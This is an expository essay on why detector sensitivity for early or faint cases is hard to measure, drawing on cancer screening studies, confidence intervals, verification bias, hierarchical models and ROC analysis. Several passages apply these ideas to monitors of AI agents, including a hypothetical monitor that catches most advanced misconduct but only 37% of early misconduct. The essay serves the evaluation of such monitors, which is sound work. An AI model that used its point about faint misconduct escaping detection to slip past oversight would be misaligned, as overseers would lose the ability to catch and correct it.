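When disease develops slowly, most missed cases stay hidden until the next screen, so estimated sensitivity is too high. A test that finds 30% of cancers can seem to find 60%. The estimate is too low when disease develops quickly, because many interval cancers counted as misses did not exist at the time of the screen. Lange and colleagues similarly concluded that empirical sensitivity tends to exceed true sensitivity when the screening interval is short relative to the sojourn time, unless true sensitivity is already high. The overestimate is somewhat smaller in later rounds of regular screening. With a sojourn time of four years and a true sensitivity of 50%, the estimate eventually falls from 78% to 72% under the same assumptions.

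They applied their model to digital mammography, for which an American research consortium had reported an empirical sensitivity of 87%. That corresponds to a true sensitivity of 82% if the mean sojourn time is 3.6 years, an estimate from breast screening trials. (The formula above would give a lower value, but it does not apply to repeated screens.) More recent studies suggest longer sojourn times, and with those the same empirical sensitivity could correspond to a true sensitivity as low as 58%, according to Fred Hutch Cancer Center.

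Overdiagnosis is the detection of a cancer that would never have caused symptoms. Such a cancer counts as a detection if a test finds it, but not as a miss if the test doesn't, because it never becomes an interval case. A test that is highly sensitive to harmless tumours can therefore have excellent empirical sensitivity, regardless of whether it benefits patients.

Dropping the screen-detected cases from the formula can reduce the error. The proportional incidence method compares the number of interval cancers after a negative test with the number that would have surfaced over the same period without screening. If ten would have surfaced and two did, sensitivity is 80%. *Sensitivity of latex agglutination faecal occult blood test in the Florence District*, a study of bowel screening, reports results by both methods. Screening had found 65 cancers, and six more surfaced within a year. Sensitivity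 was about 92% by the usual formula and 83% by the incidence method. Over two years, with 16 interval cancers, it was about 80% by the usual formula and just under 72% by the incidence method.

The one-year result implies that only about 35 cancers would have surfaced in that year without screening. Six of those surfaced as interval cancers, so only about 29 of the 65 that the test found would have surfaced within the year. The other 36 or so, more than half, would have stayed hidden for longer, but the usual formula counts all of them toward the test's sensitivity. The incidence method assumes that people who attend screening have the same underlying risk as everyone else. If their risk were higher, the method would understate sensitivity. It also doesn't correct for changes of stage, since an interval case still has to be classified by its stage at diagnosis.

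### Four kinds of sensitivity

Developers of a screening test usually study it first in patients, then in stored samples and then in people undergoing screening, roughly the order Pepe and colleagues set out in 2001. All these studies report a "sensitivity", but they measure different things. The measure that matters for screening is preclinical sensitivity, the chance that the test is positive in someone who has detectable disease but no diagnosis yet. In *Sensitivity measures in studies of cancer early detection biomarkers*, Zhao, Gulati and colleagues (2025) named each version and simulated how far the others depart from preclinical sensitivity.

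Clinical sensitivity is the share of already diagnosed patients whom the test flags. It is generally too high an estimate of sensitivity in screening, because these patients' cancers had grown enough for doctors to find them without the test. *MCD Test Validation*, a presentation on multicancer blood tests (Etzioni, 2024), gives the unrepresentative case mix in studies of diagnosed patients as another reason. The drop when a test moves to screening can be large. *A general framework combining individual cancer models to project downstaging* (Lange, Gogebakan and colleagues, 2023) cites one multicancer blood test whose median sensitivity across cancers was 70% in diagnosed patients and 27% in a prospective study. Etzioni thinks that sensitivity for early stages may fall less than overall sensitivity. This makes sense, because part of the overall fall comes from the change in stage mix, which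 cannot affect sensitivity for a single stage.

To measure archived-sample sensitivity, investigators store blood from people without symptoms, wait for some of them to develop cancer, and then test those people's samples together with samples from a random group of controls (Baker and Etzioni, *Prediagnostic evaluation of multicancer detection tests*). Zhao and colleagues found that the estimate is too high for samples taken shortly before diagnosis, when the disease is near the end of its hidden period and easiest to detect. It may be too low for samples taken long before diagnosis, because some of those predate the disease.

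The test's specificity also affects its archived-sample sensitivity, because the study counts false alarms on samples that predate the disease as detections. Suppose that 40% of the samples predate the disease and that the test flags half of the rest. With a specificity of 99%, the archived-sample sensitivity is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 1%, or 30.4%. With a specificity of 90%, it rises to 34%, although the test finds no more disease.

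A study of asbestos workers, *Prediagnostic detection of mesothelioma by circulating calretinin and mesothelin*, shows the effect of timing in real samples. Mesothelioma is a cancer of the lining of the lungs and other organs, and calretinin and mesothelin are blood proteins that can indicate it. At 98% specificity, calretinin alone detected 26% of cases in samples taken 1 to 44 months before diagnosis. The two markers together detected 56% of cases in samples from the last six months before diagnosis. That group had only nine cases, five of which were detected, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 21% to 86%.

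Prospective empirical sensitivity is the ratio of screen-detected cases to screen-detected plus interval cases. Zhao and colleagues found that it is too high when the sojourn time is long relative to the screening interval, for the reasons given above. It also depends on the examinations that follow a positive result. If a blood test flags 60% of cancers but the follow-up scans find only 80% of those, the programme detects 48% of cancers. In Etzioni's terms, the test sensitivity is 60% and the episode sensitivity is 48%. Etzioni notes that empirical sensitivity estimates episode sensitivity, so poor scans can make a good blood test look less sensitive than it is. A patient whose tumour is missed by the scan initially counts as a false positive and may later become an interval case.

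These distinctions affect how to read the Galleri results. The 51.5% in CCGA3 is a clinical sensitivity, and the 39.3% in PATHFINDER 2 is a prospective empirical sensitivity. Chang and colleagues' standardised figures, which came close to the PATHFINDER 2 result, start from clinical sensitivity. The standardised figures and the PATHFINDER 2 result are therefore both proxies that can exceed preclinical sensitivity, so the share of preclinical cancers that Galleri finds could be lower than either.

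### Unequal checking of positives and negatives

Verification bias arises when researchers check negative results less thoroughly than positive ones. In partial verification, some people never have the reference test, the more trustworthy examination used to decide who has the disease. In differential verification, positives and negatives have different reference tests. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, explain that if only positives have the reference test, studies overestimate sensitivity, because they find few of the misses, and underestimate specificity. If positives have a better reference test than negatives, studies overestimate both measures.

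In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) work through a hypothetical screening study of 500 people. Everyone has a scan, but far more agree to a biopsy after an abnormal scan than after a normal one.

| Scan result | People | Biopsies | Disease found | Expected if all had biopsies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
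| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, a sensitivity of 91%. But only 40 of the 400 people with normal scans had a biopsy. Five of those 40 had disease, so at that rate about 50 of the 400 would have it. Extending the biopsy results to everyone scanned gives a corrected sensitivity of 67 out of 117, or 57%. The same correction raises specificity from 58% to 91%.

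This correction, which the statisticians Begg and Greenes proposed, assumes that doctors chose whom to biopsy based only on the scan. If they chose the 40 people because of other worrying signs, disease would be more common among them than among the other 360, and 57% would be too low. The corrected sensitivity also depends heavily on a few missed cases. With two missed cases instead of five, it would be 77%, and with one it would be 87%. Cronin and Vickers point to a published study of cervical screening with a corrected sensitivity of 100%. The study had no known missed cases, and a single one would have reduced the figure to about 70%.

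Screening programmes usually have differential verification. People with positive results get scans and biopsies, while the programme waits to see whether disease appears in people with negative results. *Estimating Cancer Screening Sensitivity and Specificity Using Healthcare Utilization Data* uses the term "accuracy assessment interval" for the period after a test that researchers use to judge whether the result was right. Waiting is a weak reference test for early disease because a one-year wait misses a tumour that stays silent for five years, even if a biopsy could have found it. A longer wait reveals more missed cases but also adds disease that began after the test, as the two-year follow-up of SYMPLIFY showed. Pavlou and colleagues cite a review of MRI for early multiple sclerosis in which studies with shorter follow-up tended to overestimate sensitivity.

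A reference test may miss faint cases even when everyone receives it. Suppose a study uses a scan as the reference for evaluating a blood test. If both miss the smallest tumours, the study records those people as healthy and their negative blood tests as correct. If the two tests miss different cases, some of the blood test's correct alarms will count as false. The direction of the error therefore depends on whether the two tests tend to fail on the same people. Similar problems arise when people check only the AI runs that a monitor has flagged.

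### Remedies and their assumptions

The easiest improvement is to label each estimate with how it was measured. A reader who sees "prospective empirical sensitivity, one-year follow-up, stage at diagnosis" knows which errors to suspect. Zhao and colleagues recommend separate labels for estimates from each phase of development. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Opportunities and Challenges for the Development and Adoption of Multicancer Detection Tests* (2025), four participants called for standards for measures of sensitivity. Another participant noted that sensitivity tends to drop as tests move from early to later phases of study. Labels do not correct the estimates, however, and they help only readers who can judge the likely direction of the bias. For stored samples and prospective studies, that requires some idea of the sojourn time.

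Researchers use models to try to estimate the cases missing from the count. For multicancer tests, Lange and colleagues used a model with five states: no cancer, hidden early, hidden advanced, diagnosed early and diagnosed advanced. The rates of movement between these states determine how many missed early cancers are later diagnosed at an early stage, are diagnosed at an advanced stage or stay hidden. These rates cannot be determined from registry data alone, so the team had to assume mean sojourn times. For lung cancer, models with hidden early periods of 1.7 and 3.7 years fitted the registry data about equally well. The team also assumed that the rates are constant over time and that sensitivity is constant within each stage, though the latter is doubtful for a test whose signal grows with the tumour.

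The 2026 analysis of the ovarian trial used a similar model, but with screening records for individual women, so it could estimate sensitivity as well as the rates. One group in the trial had yearly blood tests, with ultrasound after suspicious results. The usual formula gave a sensitivity of 88.4% for high-grade serous cancers across all stages (152 of 172). Lange and colleagues first obtained a best fit of 100% for both early and late disease. Because this is the highest possible value, they could not reliably estimate the uncertainty. A second analysis, which added moderate prior assumptions about sensitivity, gave 85.5% for early disease, with a 95% credible interval of 57.4% to 99.1%. The hidden early period lasted only about four months on average. With yearly tests, only about a third of tumours would be in that period at the time of a test, so even an excellent test would find most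 of these cancers late.

An early sensitivity of 85.5% seems to contradict the 25% in Pinsky and colleagues' ovarian model. The two models may describe different tests and different types of ovarian cancer, but the definition of hidden disease probably matters too. In the 2026 model, the hidden early period begins when the trial's tests have some chance of detecting the tumour. A model that started this period earlier would have a longer period and a lower sensitivity within it, but could predict much the same diagnoses.

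Baker (2024), in *Quantifying Overdiagnosis for Multicancer Detection Tests*, objects to such models on principle. He argues that if hidden disease means disease the test can detect, it is unclear what it would mean for the test to miss it. Some modellers reply that hidden disease covers whatever a test free of technical errors would find, so a cancer overlooked because of a blurred image or a reader's mistake counts as a miss. Baker's own method leaves sensitivity out of the model by assuming that once a cancer is detectable by screening and follow-up, it remains so. His objection seems right within limits, and it means that a modelled sensitivity is hard to interpret without the length of the hidden period to which it applies, known as the sojourn time. The data may not separate sensitivity from sojourn time anyway. Hijazy and Zempléni (2020), in *How well can screening sensitivity and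 sojourn time be estimated?*, found a correlation of −0.83 between estimates of the two in simulated breast screening.

The most direct remedy is to give a more accurate test to everyone, or to a random sample of people with negative results, at the time of screening. This records the stage before it can change. Random selection also makes Begg and Greenes' assumption true, because symptoms don't influence who gets checked. But when the disease is rare, finding enough missed cases this way is expensive. If 50 people in 10,000 have the disease and the screening test finds half of them, a random sample of 1,000 negatives will contain only two or three missed cases.

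Repeating the reference test can help if it sometimes misses early disease. A scan that finds 70% of early tumours would find 91% in two attempts if the attempts were independent. But if the first scan missed a tumour because it was too small, a second scan on the same day will probably miss it too. A scan six months later may find it, but then researchers have to decide whether the tumour was present at the original test and at what stage, which again requires assumptions about how fast it grew. Pavlou and colleagues add that giving everyone the same reference test may not be ethical, particularly when it is invasive. For a blood test that looks for dozens of cancers, no single examination could reliably rule out all of them in a person who feels well.

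## What a handful of early cases can show

Dividing cases by stage and then by type can leave very few cases in some groups. The CCGA3 study of the Galleri blood test included 849 stage I cancers, but 576 were cancers of the breast, womb, lung or prostate. In the counts that Dias and colleagues used, 14 of the 22 specific cancer types had fewer than 20 stage I cases each. The test flagged all six stage I cancers of the liver and bile duct and none of the 11 stage I thyroid cancers. These results don't establish that its sensitivity is 100% for one and zero for the other, since a few more patients could easily have changed both figures.

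### Intervals for small groups

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that, over many repetitions of a study, would produce a range containing the true value 95% of the time. If a detector flags a share *p* of *n* cases, the textbook interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

This formula fails in small groups. For the six liver cancers, *p* is 1, so the term under the root is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. For stage II bladder cancer, where the test flagged one of 11 cases, the interval runs from −8% to 26%.

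The Wilson interval avoids both faults. It keeps every possible true sensitivity that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, and it calculates the standard error from the possible true value instead of the observed one. With *z* = 1.96, the result is

Centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Half-width = *z* / (1 + *z*²/*n*) × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²]

The centre of the Wilson interval is closer to 50% than the observed share is, roughly where the share would be if the study had two more detections and two more misses. The interval is 61–100% for the liver cancers, 0–26% for the thyroid cancers and 2–38% for the bladder cancers. It is much narrower for stage I breast cancer, at 1.3–5.4%, with 7 detections in 265 cases.

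Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared methods for calculating intervals on 80,000 simulated test sets of 3 to 100 items. Even with 100 items, the textbook 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, and consider the "exact" Clopper–Pearson interval too wide in practice. They also warn that related items, such as several questions about one passage, carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Twenty variants of a single attack are therefore much weaker evidence about a monitor than twenty different attacks.

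### When a detector misses nothing

By the rule of three, zero misses in *n* cases is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3/*n*. If the true miss rate is *r*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent cases is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *r* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

A detector that catches all 20 of its early cases could thus still miss 15% of such cases. The exact limit is 13.9%, which *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports for zero errors in 20 trials of an AI evaluation method. With 54 trials, the exact limit is 5.4% and the shortcut gives 5.6%. For very small groups, the shortcut overstates the limit, giving 50% instead of 39% for six cases.

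The 3 in the rule comes from using a one-sided 95% limit. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for estimating how many records in a database match a description, uses a 90% limit, so its bound is about 2.3/*n*. Two detectors with the same perfect record can therefore have different published limits if their reports use different confidence levels.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to find how many trials are needed to rule out a given failure rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a failure rate of 1% with 95% assurance takes 299 trials without a failure. Kaur, who credits the underlying bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, also shows that a record without failures does little to distinguish one low rate from another. For a detector, a run of 20 detections without a miss is about a third as likely if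 the miss rate is 10% as it is if the rate is 5%, so such a run is only weak evidence for the lower rate.

### Five of twenty against four of twenty

In a study of security logs from August 2026, the ranking of detectors depended on a small group of faint cases. For *From Noise to Signal*, Henshaw and Karmakar (2026) staged normal and hostile logins on a small test network and condensed hundreds of log events into 75 written scenarios. They graded each scenario from 0 (legitimate) to 5 (critical) before looking at any detector's output. Grades 2 to 5 counted as anomalies. The 20 scenarios at grade 2 were borderline cases, such as several failed logins followed by a successful one from the same address.

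The study gave the scenarios to three language models and compared their results with those of Wazuh, a security tool that applies fixed rules, and OpenSearch, which looks for statistical deviations from past activity. The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals calculated from the study's counts.

| Detector | Borderline anomalies flagged, of 20 | 95% interval | Clearer anomalies flagged, of 31 |
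|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 (80%) | 58–92% | 29 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11 (55%) | 34–74% | 24 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 5 (25%) | 11–47% | 11 |
| Wazuh | 4 (20%) | 8–42% | 12 |
| OpenSearch | 3 (15%) | 5–36% | 10 |

GPT-OSS flagged one more borderline anomaly than Wazuh, but the confidence intervals for their sensitivities, 11–47% and 8–42%, overlap almost entirely, so the cases are too few to rank the two detectors. If the true sensitivities were 25% and 20%, a study that tested each detector on a separate set of scenarios would need about 1,100 borderline anomalies per detector to have an 80% chance of showing the difference.

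The 25% also treats unusable answers and wrong answers alike. GPT-OSS gave a usable answer for only five of the 20 borderline scenarios, and all five were correct. The other 15 outputs broke the required format, and Henshaw and Karmakar counted them as failures to detect, not as verdicts of "normal". This is fair for judging the whole system, since an unusable answer raises no alarm, but unfair as a measure of the model's judgement. Counting only the usable answers gives five correct out of five, but the interval of 57–100% is too wide to be of much use. When Henshaw and Karmakar repeated the whole evaluation twice, fewer than 40% of the model's outputs were valid each time.

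A small number of cases can still show a large difference between detectors. Llama flagged 16 borderline anomalies and Wazuh flagged four, and their intervals are far apart. The two can also be compared scenario by scenario, because every detector received the same ones. This paired comparison uses only the scenarios that one detector caught and the other missed. Even if Llama missed all four that Wazuh caught, the split would be 16 to 4. If the detectors were equally good, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur about 1% of the time.

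The comparison between Qwen and Wazuh is less clear because it depends on how many scenarios both detectors caught. If Qwen caught everything that Wazuh did, then Qwen alone caught 7 scenarios and Wazuh alone caught none. If the detectors were equally good, a split at least that uneven would have a probability of 1.6%. If they caught entirely different scenarios, the split is 11 to 4, and the probability rises to 12%. The totals alone don't determine which detector is better, so publishing the results for each scenario would be more informative than reporting the totals more precisely.

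Henshaw and Karmakar also conclude that the two conventional tools were worse at detecting borderline anomalies than clearer ones. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Wazuh flagged 39% of the clearer anomalies and 20% of the borderline ones, with overlapping intervals of 24–56% and 8–42%. These intervals don't account for how the scenarios were chosen. The researchers wrote them to represent typical behaviour on one network, and another team's 20 borderline cases might have been easier or harder to detect.

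### How many early cases are enough

Researchers can work out the necessary number of cases in advance. *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* gives a standard formula, due to Buderer. For an expected sensitivity *Se*, a margin of *d* on either side and a base rate *b*, a study with 95% confidence needs

Cases = 1.96² × *Se* × (1 − *Se*) / *d*²

People to screen = cases / *b*

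When nobody knows the sensitivity, the cautious assumption is 50%, because *Se* × (1 − *Se*) is largest there. Estimating sensitivity to within ten points then requires 97 cases at the stage in question. If 1% of people have a case at that stage, a group of about 9,700 people will include 97 cases on average, but researchers have to screen about 11,400 for a 95% chance of including at least that many. If 1% is the base rate for all stages together and a third of cases are early, the average rises to about 29,000. Halving the margin to five points roughly quadruples the number of cases and people needed.

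Even then, the calculation assumes that researchers identify every case among the people screened, including those the detector missed. Although CCGA3 recruited people already known to have cancer, only breast and womb cancer had at least 97 stage I cases.

An optimistic assumption about sensitivity makes a small sample look sufficient. *Neonatal sepsis*, a study of a blood marker for severe infection in newborns, assumed a sensitivity of 89% and a margin of ten points. The formula requires only 38 confirmed cases under those assumptions, but would require 93 at a sensitivity of 60%. The researchers recruited 75 newborns, some with infection and some without, and also planned to compare early-onset and late-onset infections. If the 38 cases split evenly between these two groups, the margin in each would grow to about 14 points, even if the assumed sensitivity were right.

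The published nomogram, a chart for reading off the sample size, is a poor guide for early detection because it covers only expected sensitivities from 70% to 97%. It omits weaker tests on the grounds that they may not be worth investigating, but a test that finds 40% of early cases may be the best available. Sensitivities near 50% also require the largest studies.

### Merging stages and choosing subgroups

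Researchers with too few cases often merge two stages, which works reasonably well if the detector performs about equally at both. In CCGA3, the test flagged 13 of 21 pancreatic cancers at stage I (62%) and 12 of 20 at stage II (60%). Merging them gives 25 of 41 (61%) and narrows the confidence interval from 41–79% for stage I alone to 46–74%. However, similar results from about 20 cases at each stage do not prove that the true sensitivities are similar.

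Merging stages I and II works badly for breast cancer. The test flagged 2.6% of cases at stage I and 47.5% at stage II, but the merged sensitivity is 20.9%, with a narrow interval of 17–25% that contains neither figure. This is a smaller version of the case-mix problem, so reports that merge stages should also give the counts for each one.

Choosing subgroups after seeing the results is a more serious problem, because small groups produce extreme results by chance. Suppose there are 20 types of event with six early cases each, and a detector has a true sensitivity of 50% for all of them. It has about a 27% chance of catching all six cases of at least one type, and about a 90% chance of catching five or more of at least one type. A developer could therefore usually report a type for which early detection appears excellent. The Wilson interval does not correct for this, because it assumes the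 group was chosen without looking at the results.

It is better to name the subgroups before the study, report all of them and check any surprising success on new cases. A reason independent of the results, such as evidence that certain tumours release more DNA, can also justify a subgroup.

In a supplementary analysis, for example, Dias and colleagues used an algorithm to sort cancers into four clusters by the test's sensitivity in CCGA3, then fitted a model with those clusters to the same results. As expected, it matched the data better than a model whose groups came mainly from the literature, because those results had determined the clusters. Dias and colleagues rightly did not adopt it as their main model.

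### Borrowing strength from other cancers

Hierarchical models are a compromise between merging groups, which treats them as identical, and analyzing them separately, which treats them as unrelated. They estimate a sensitivity for each group but let results from the other groups influence it, more strongly when the groups appear similar. Statisticians call this borrowing strength.

Dias and colleagues built several such models for the CCGA3 data. They assumed that the number of detections for cancer type *j* at stage *k* follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of tosses of a biased coin. Each case is a toss, and the sensitivity *p*ⱼₖ is the chance of heads. They worked with the log-odds of the sensitivity, *μ*ⱼₖ = ln[*p*ⱼₖ / (1 − *p*ⱼₖ)], which can take any real value.

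Their base model shares nothing between cancer types. It requires only that sensitivity never falls as stage rises:

*μ*ⱼ₁ ≤ *μ*ⱼ₂ ≤ *μ*ⱼ₃ ≤ *μ*ⱼ₄

Assuming that sensitivity does not fall from one stage to the next adds information on its own. For bladder cancer, the observed sensitivity is 33% at stage I and 9% at stage II. Under this assumption, the estimates become 12% and 20%, and the interval for stage I narrows from 10–70% to 2–32%. The biological argument for the assumption is that a growing tumour sheds more DNA. But patients at different stages are different people, possibly with different subtypes of cancer, so sensitivity across a group could fall with stage even if it rises within every tumour. Dias and colleagues suggest asking experts to confirm that the assumption holds for groups.

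The base model also works poorly where the test found all the cases or none. For the 11 undetected stage I thyroid cancers, its 95% interval runs from 0.0000 to 0.0000, which is as implausible as the textbook interval for six out of six. The cause is probably the prior, the distribution that a Bayesian model assumes before it uses the data. The team chose a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 on the log-odds scale and described it as non-informative, but it puts less than 4% of its probability on sensitivities between 1% and 99%. The data outweigh the prior where the test both found and missed cases, but not where it did only one.

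They then compared three ways to share information between cancers:

- An exchangeable model assumes that the log-odds at a given stage come from a common normal distribution, with a mean and a standard deviation that the model estimates from the data.
- A mixture model estimates the probability that each cancer belongs to this common distribution. Unusual cancers then have less influence on the others.
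- A class model defines groups of cancers in advance and shares information only within each group.

The team compared the models using the residual deviance, which should be close to the number of data points (here 100), and the deviance information criterion (DIC), which also penalises complexity. Lower DIC values are better.

| What cancer types share | Residual deviance | DIC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 92.7 | 361.4 |
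| Stage IV only | 98.6 | 369.7 |
| Every stage, excluding bladder, kidney and thyroid | 109.7 | 384.0 |
| Every stage, mixture by type and stage | 103.6 | 388.8 |
| Every stage, all types | 117.8 | 400.3 |
| Every stage, within two classes | 122.4 | 401.8 |

The data best supported sharing information across cancers at stage IV, where sharing is least useful because the test already finds most cancers. Dias and colleagues therefore chose the exchangeable model that shares information at every stage but excludes three cancers likely to have low sensitivity. This model fits somewhat worse but can improve the early-stage estimates. The base model may fit best in the table partly because its prior lets it match results of 0% and 100% exactly.

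Even the chosen model gained little precision, because sensitivity varies so much between cancers. Its estimate of typical sensitivity at stage I was 24%, with a standard deviation between cancers of 1.45 on the log-odds scale. That implies true sensitivities from about 2% to 84% for the middle 95% of cancer types, a range so wide that data from the group do little to narrow the estimate for any one cancer.

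A rough calculation for ovarian cancer, with five detections in ten stage I cases, shows the effect. Without the stage constraint, the model's estimate is approximately a weighted average of the cancer's own log-odds of detection and the group mean. The cancer's own log-odds have weight *τ*² / (*τ*² + *v*), where *τ* is the standard deviation between cancers and *v* is the sampling variance, here 0.4. With *τ* = 1.45, this weight is 84%, so the estimate moves from 50% to about 45% and the standard error on the log-odds scale falls by only 8%. If *τ* were 0.5, the estimate would move to 33% and the standard error would fall by 38%.

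The mixture model could not reliably identify which cancers were exceptional. It singled out melanoma at stage I from two cases, but not bladder or kidney cancer, which earlier research had suggested were different. Small groups make it harder to tell whether sharing information between them is justified, and they also limit the estimates themselves. Similar methods are now used for results on subgroups of AI tests. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a validation score for choosing among them, partly because criteria such as the DIC cannot compare smoothed estimates with raw ones.

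### A poor test or a short early stage

So far the number of cases has been known. In screening it is not, so researchers have to estimate sensitivity together with the sojourn time. At the first screen,

Detection rate = sensitivity × share of people with hidden disease

The longer a disease stays hidden, the more people have it at any moment. A low detection rate may therefore mean that the test is poor, or that the test is good but the detectable stage is so short that few people are in it at once. A poor test needs improvement, while a short stage calls for more frequent screening.

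The following example uses the simple model of hidden disease from the previous section. In both columns, 100 cancers become detectable each year.

| | Good test, short stage | Poor test, long stage |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 20% |
| Mean sojourn time | 1 year | 4 years |
| Hidden cancers at first screen | 100 | 400 |
| Found at first screen | 80 | 80 |
| Surfacing within the next year | 49 | 82 |
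| Found at second screen, one year later | 56 | 68 |

Only the interval cases can distinguish the two explanations, because a poor test leaves many more cancers to surface after the first screen. But for a cancer one twentieth as common, both columns would have four detections at the first screen, followed by an average of 2.5 or 4.1 interval cases. No analysis could reliably tell those averages apart from so few cases. Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability, meaning that different combinations of sensitivity and sojourn time predict the observed data almost equally well.

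In *Modelling multi-cancer screening data to infer on natural history of disease*, Soares, Lange and colleagues (2026) investigated how serious this would be in the NHS-Galleri trial. They used 18 simulated versions of the trial, each with about 140,000 people, half of whom had three annual screens. In one typical version, the first screen found 77 bowel cancers but only one gallbladder cancer.

They fitted the three-state and five-state models from the previous section to 18 cancer types, along with a nine-state model that separates stages I to IV instead of only early and advanced disease. For each cancer type, they checked whether the computation settled on a stable answer, whether the data could identify the sojourn times, and whether the interval for the overall sojourn time was narrow enough. To check identifiability, they fixed a sojourn time at various values and refitted the model.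 If the model fit about equally well at every value, the data contained little information about that sojourn time.

| Model | Cancer types that met all three criteria at least partly | Cancer types that met them fully |
|---|---|---|
| 3 states | 5–10 of 18 | 1–5 |
| 5 states | 3–9 | 0–4 |
| 9 states | 2–7 | 0 |

The ranges cover the 18 simulated trials. "At least partly" is a lenient standard, because it accepts an interval up to two years wide and data that rule out sojourn times only above or only below the estimate. Only bowel and lung cancer, and to a lesser extent lymphoma, usually met it under all three models. Soares and colleagues consider the five-state model about as robust as the three-state one, which is slightly generous given these counts. The five-state model is still more useful, because a model without stages cannot estimate how far screening shifts diagnoses to earlier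 stages. The researchers suggest later work might merge only stages I and II, because the trial's headline results pointed to a shift from stage IV to stage III.

Borrowing strength across cancer types helped considerably. A hierarchical version of the five-state model, in which the sensitivities and progression rates of all cancers come from common distributions, at least partly met the criteria for 12 to 16 cancer types. Adding outside information about sojourn times also helped, but when the team deliberately supplied wrong values, the estimates for each stage moved towards them.

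These counts measure whether a model's estimates are stable and precise, not whether they are correct. The team knew the true values in its simulations but did not set out to test accuracy. For gallbladder cancer in the typical trial, the hierarchical model narrowed the interval for the overall sojourn time from 0.4–2.7 years to 0.3–1.2 years, yet the data still failed the identifiability check. The extra precision came from data on other cancers, so it is only as reliable as the assumption that gallbladder cancer develops much as they do.

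## False alarms and the choice of threshold

A detector can have a different sensitivity for each stage of a case, but it has only one false-positive rate, because non-cases have no stages. Since nobody knows a case's stage at the time of the test, the threshold can't be lowered for early cases alone. A threshold low enough to catch faint cases also applies to every healthy person, or every honest run of an AI agent. A figure for early sensitivity is uninformative without the specificity at the same threshold, since a detector that flags everything finds every early case.

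The faecal immunochemical test (FIT), the usual first test in bowel screening, shows how much the threshold matters. It measures blood in stool, and people whose result exceeds the threshold are offered a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the large bowel. In *Variation in diagnostic performance of fecal immunochemical test (FIT) by cutoffs*, Ola, Seum and colleagues (2026) applied the thresholds of screening programmes in 30 countries to samples from the same 7,398 people in Germany. All of them had a colonoscopy whatever their FIT result, which avoids most of the verification bias in ordinary screening data. The colonoscopies found 54 cancers and 770 advanced precancerous lesions.

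| Threshold (µg of haemoglobin per g) | Sensitivity, cancer | Sensitivity, precancerous lesions | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 (Flanders) | 98.1% | 45.5% | 86.3% |
| 20 (Australia, Denmark) | 88.9% | 29.7% | 94.3% |
| 80 (Scotland) | 75.9% | 15.7% | 98.3% |
| 120 (England) | 55.6% | 12.2% | 98.9% |

Raising the threshold from the lowest to the highest cuts the false-positive rate from 13.7% to 1.1%. The highest threshold also misses 43% of the cancers and 73% of the precancerous lesions that the test would have found at the lowest. The cancer figures are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 41–69% at the English threshold, but detection clearly falls more for precancerous lesions than for cancers.

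A programme can still vary the threshold by characteristics it knows before testing. Sweden's programme uses 40 µg/g for women and 80 µg/g for men, which may offset the test's lower sensitivity in women. However, age and sex are weak predictors of stage.

### Curves and the areas under them

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so it is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one that scores at random.

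Each stage has its own ROC curve. Because the stages share a false-positive rate, the overall curve is the average of these curves, weighted by each stage's share of the cases. The overall ROC area is the same weighted average of the stages' areas, so it depends on the proportions of early and advanced cases but not on the base rate.

A hypothetical monitor of AI agents gives honest runs scores that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Early misconduct has a mean score of 2 and advanced misconduct a mean of 4, with the same spread. The ROC area is 0.92 for early cases and 0.998 for advanced ones. With nine advanced cases for every early one, the overall area is 0.99. Yet at a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor detects 95% of advanced cases and only 37% of early ones.

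The area can be so high because most of it comes from false-positive rates that no one would accept. A detector that catches nothing at rates below 5% and everything above has an area of 0.95. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) notes that screening tests need a very low false-positive rate, and that this need led statisticians to the partial area, which covers only a chosen range of rates. For rates from 0 to *u*, a random detector has a partial area of *u*²/2 and a perfect one has *u*. A common correction, due to McClish, rescales a partial area *A* so that these become 0.5 and 1:

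Scaled partial area = ½ × [1 + (*A* − *u*²/2) / (*u* − *u*²/2)]

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, set *u* at 10%. They simulated two detectors whose curves cross. The full areas did not distinguish the detectors, but the partial areas showed which was better at low false-positive rates. They call this region "early retrieval". "Early" refers to the top of the ranked list, not to early cases, and if anything, advanced cases tend to fill the top of the list.

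A 10% limit on the false-positive rate is still far too lenient for many monitors, since it allows 1,000 false alarms in 10,000 honest runs. *Two-Way Partial AUC and Its Properties* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2015) also objects that such a limit controls sensitivity only indirectly, and proposes a partial area under the ROC curve with limits on both sensitivity and the false-positive rate.

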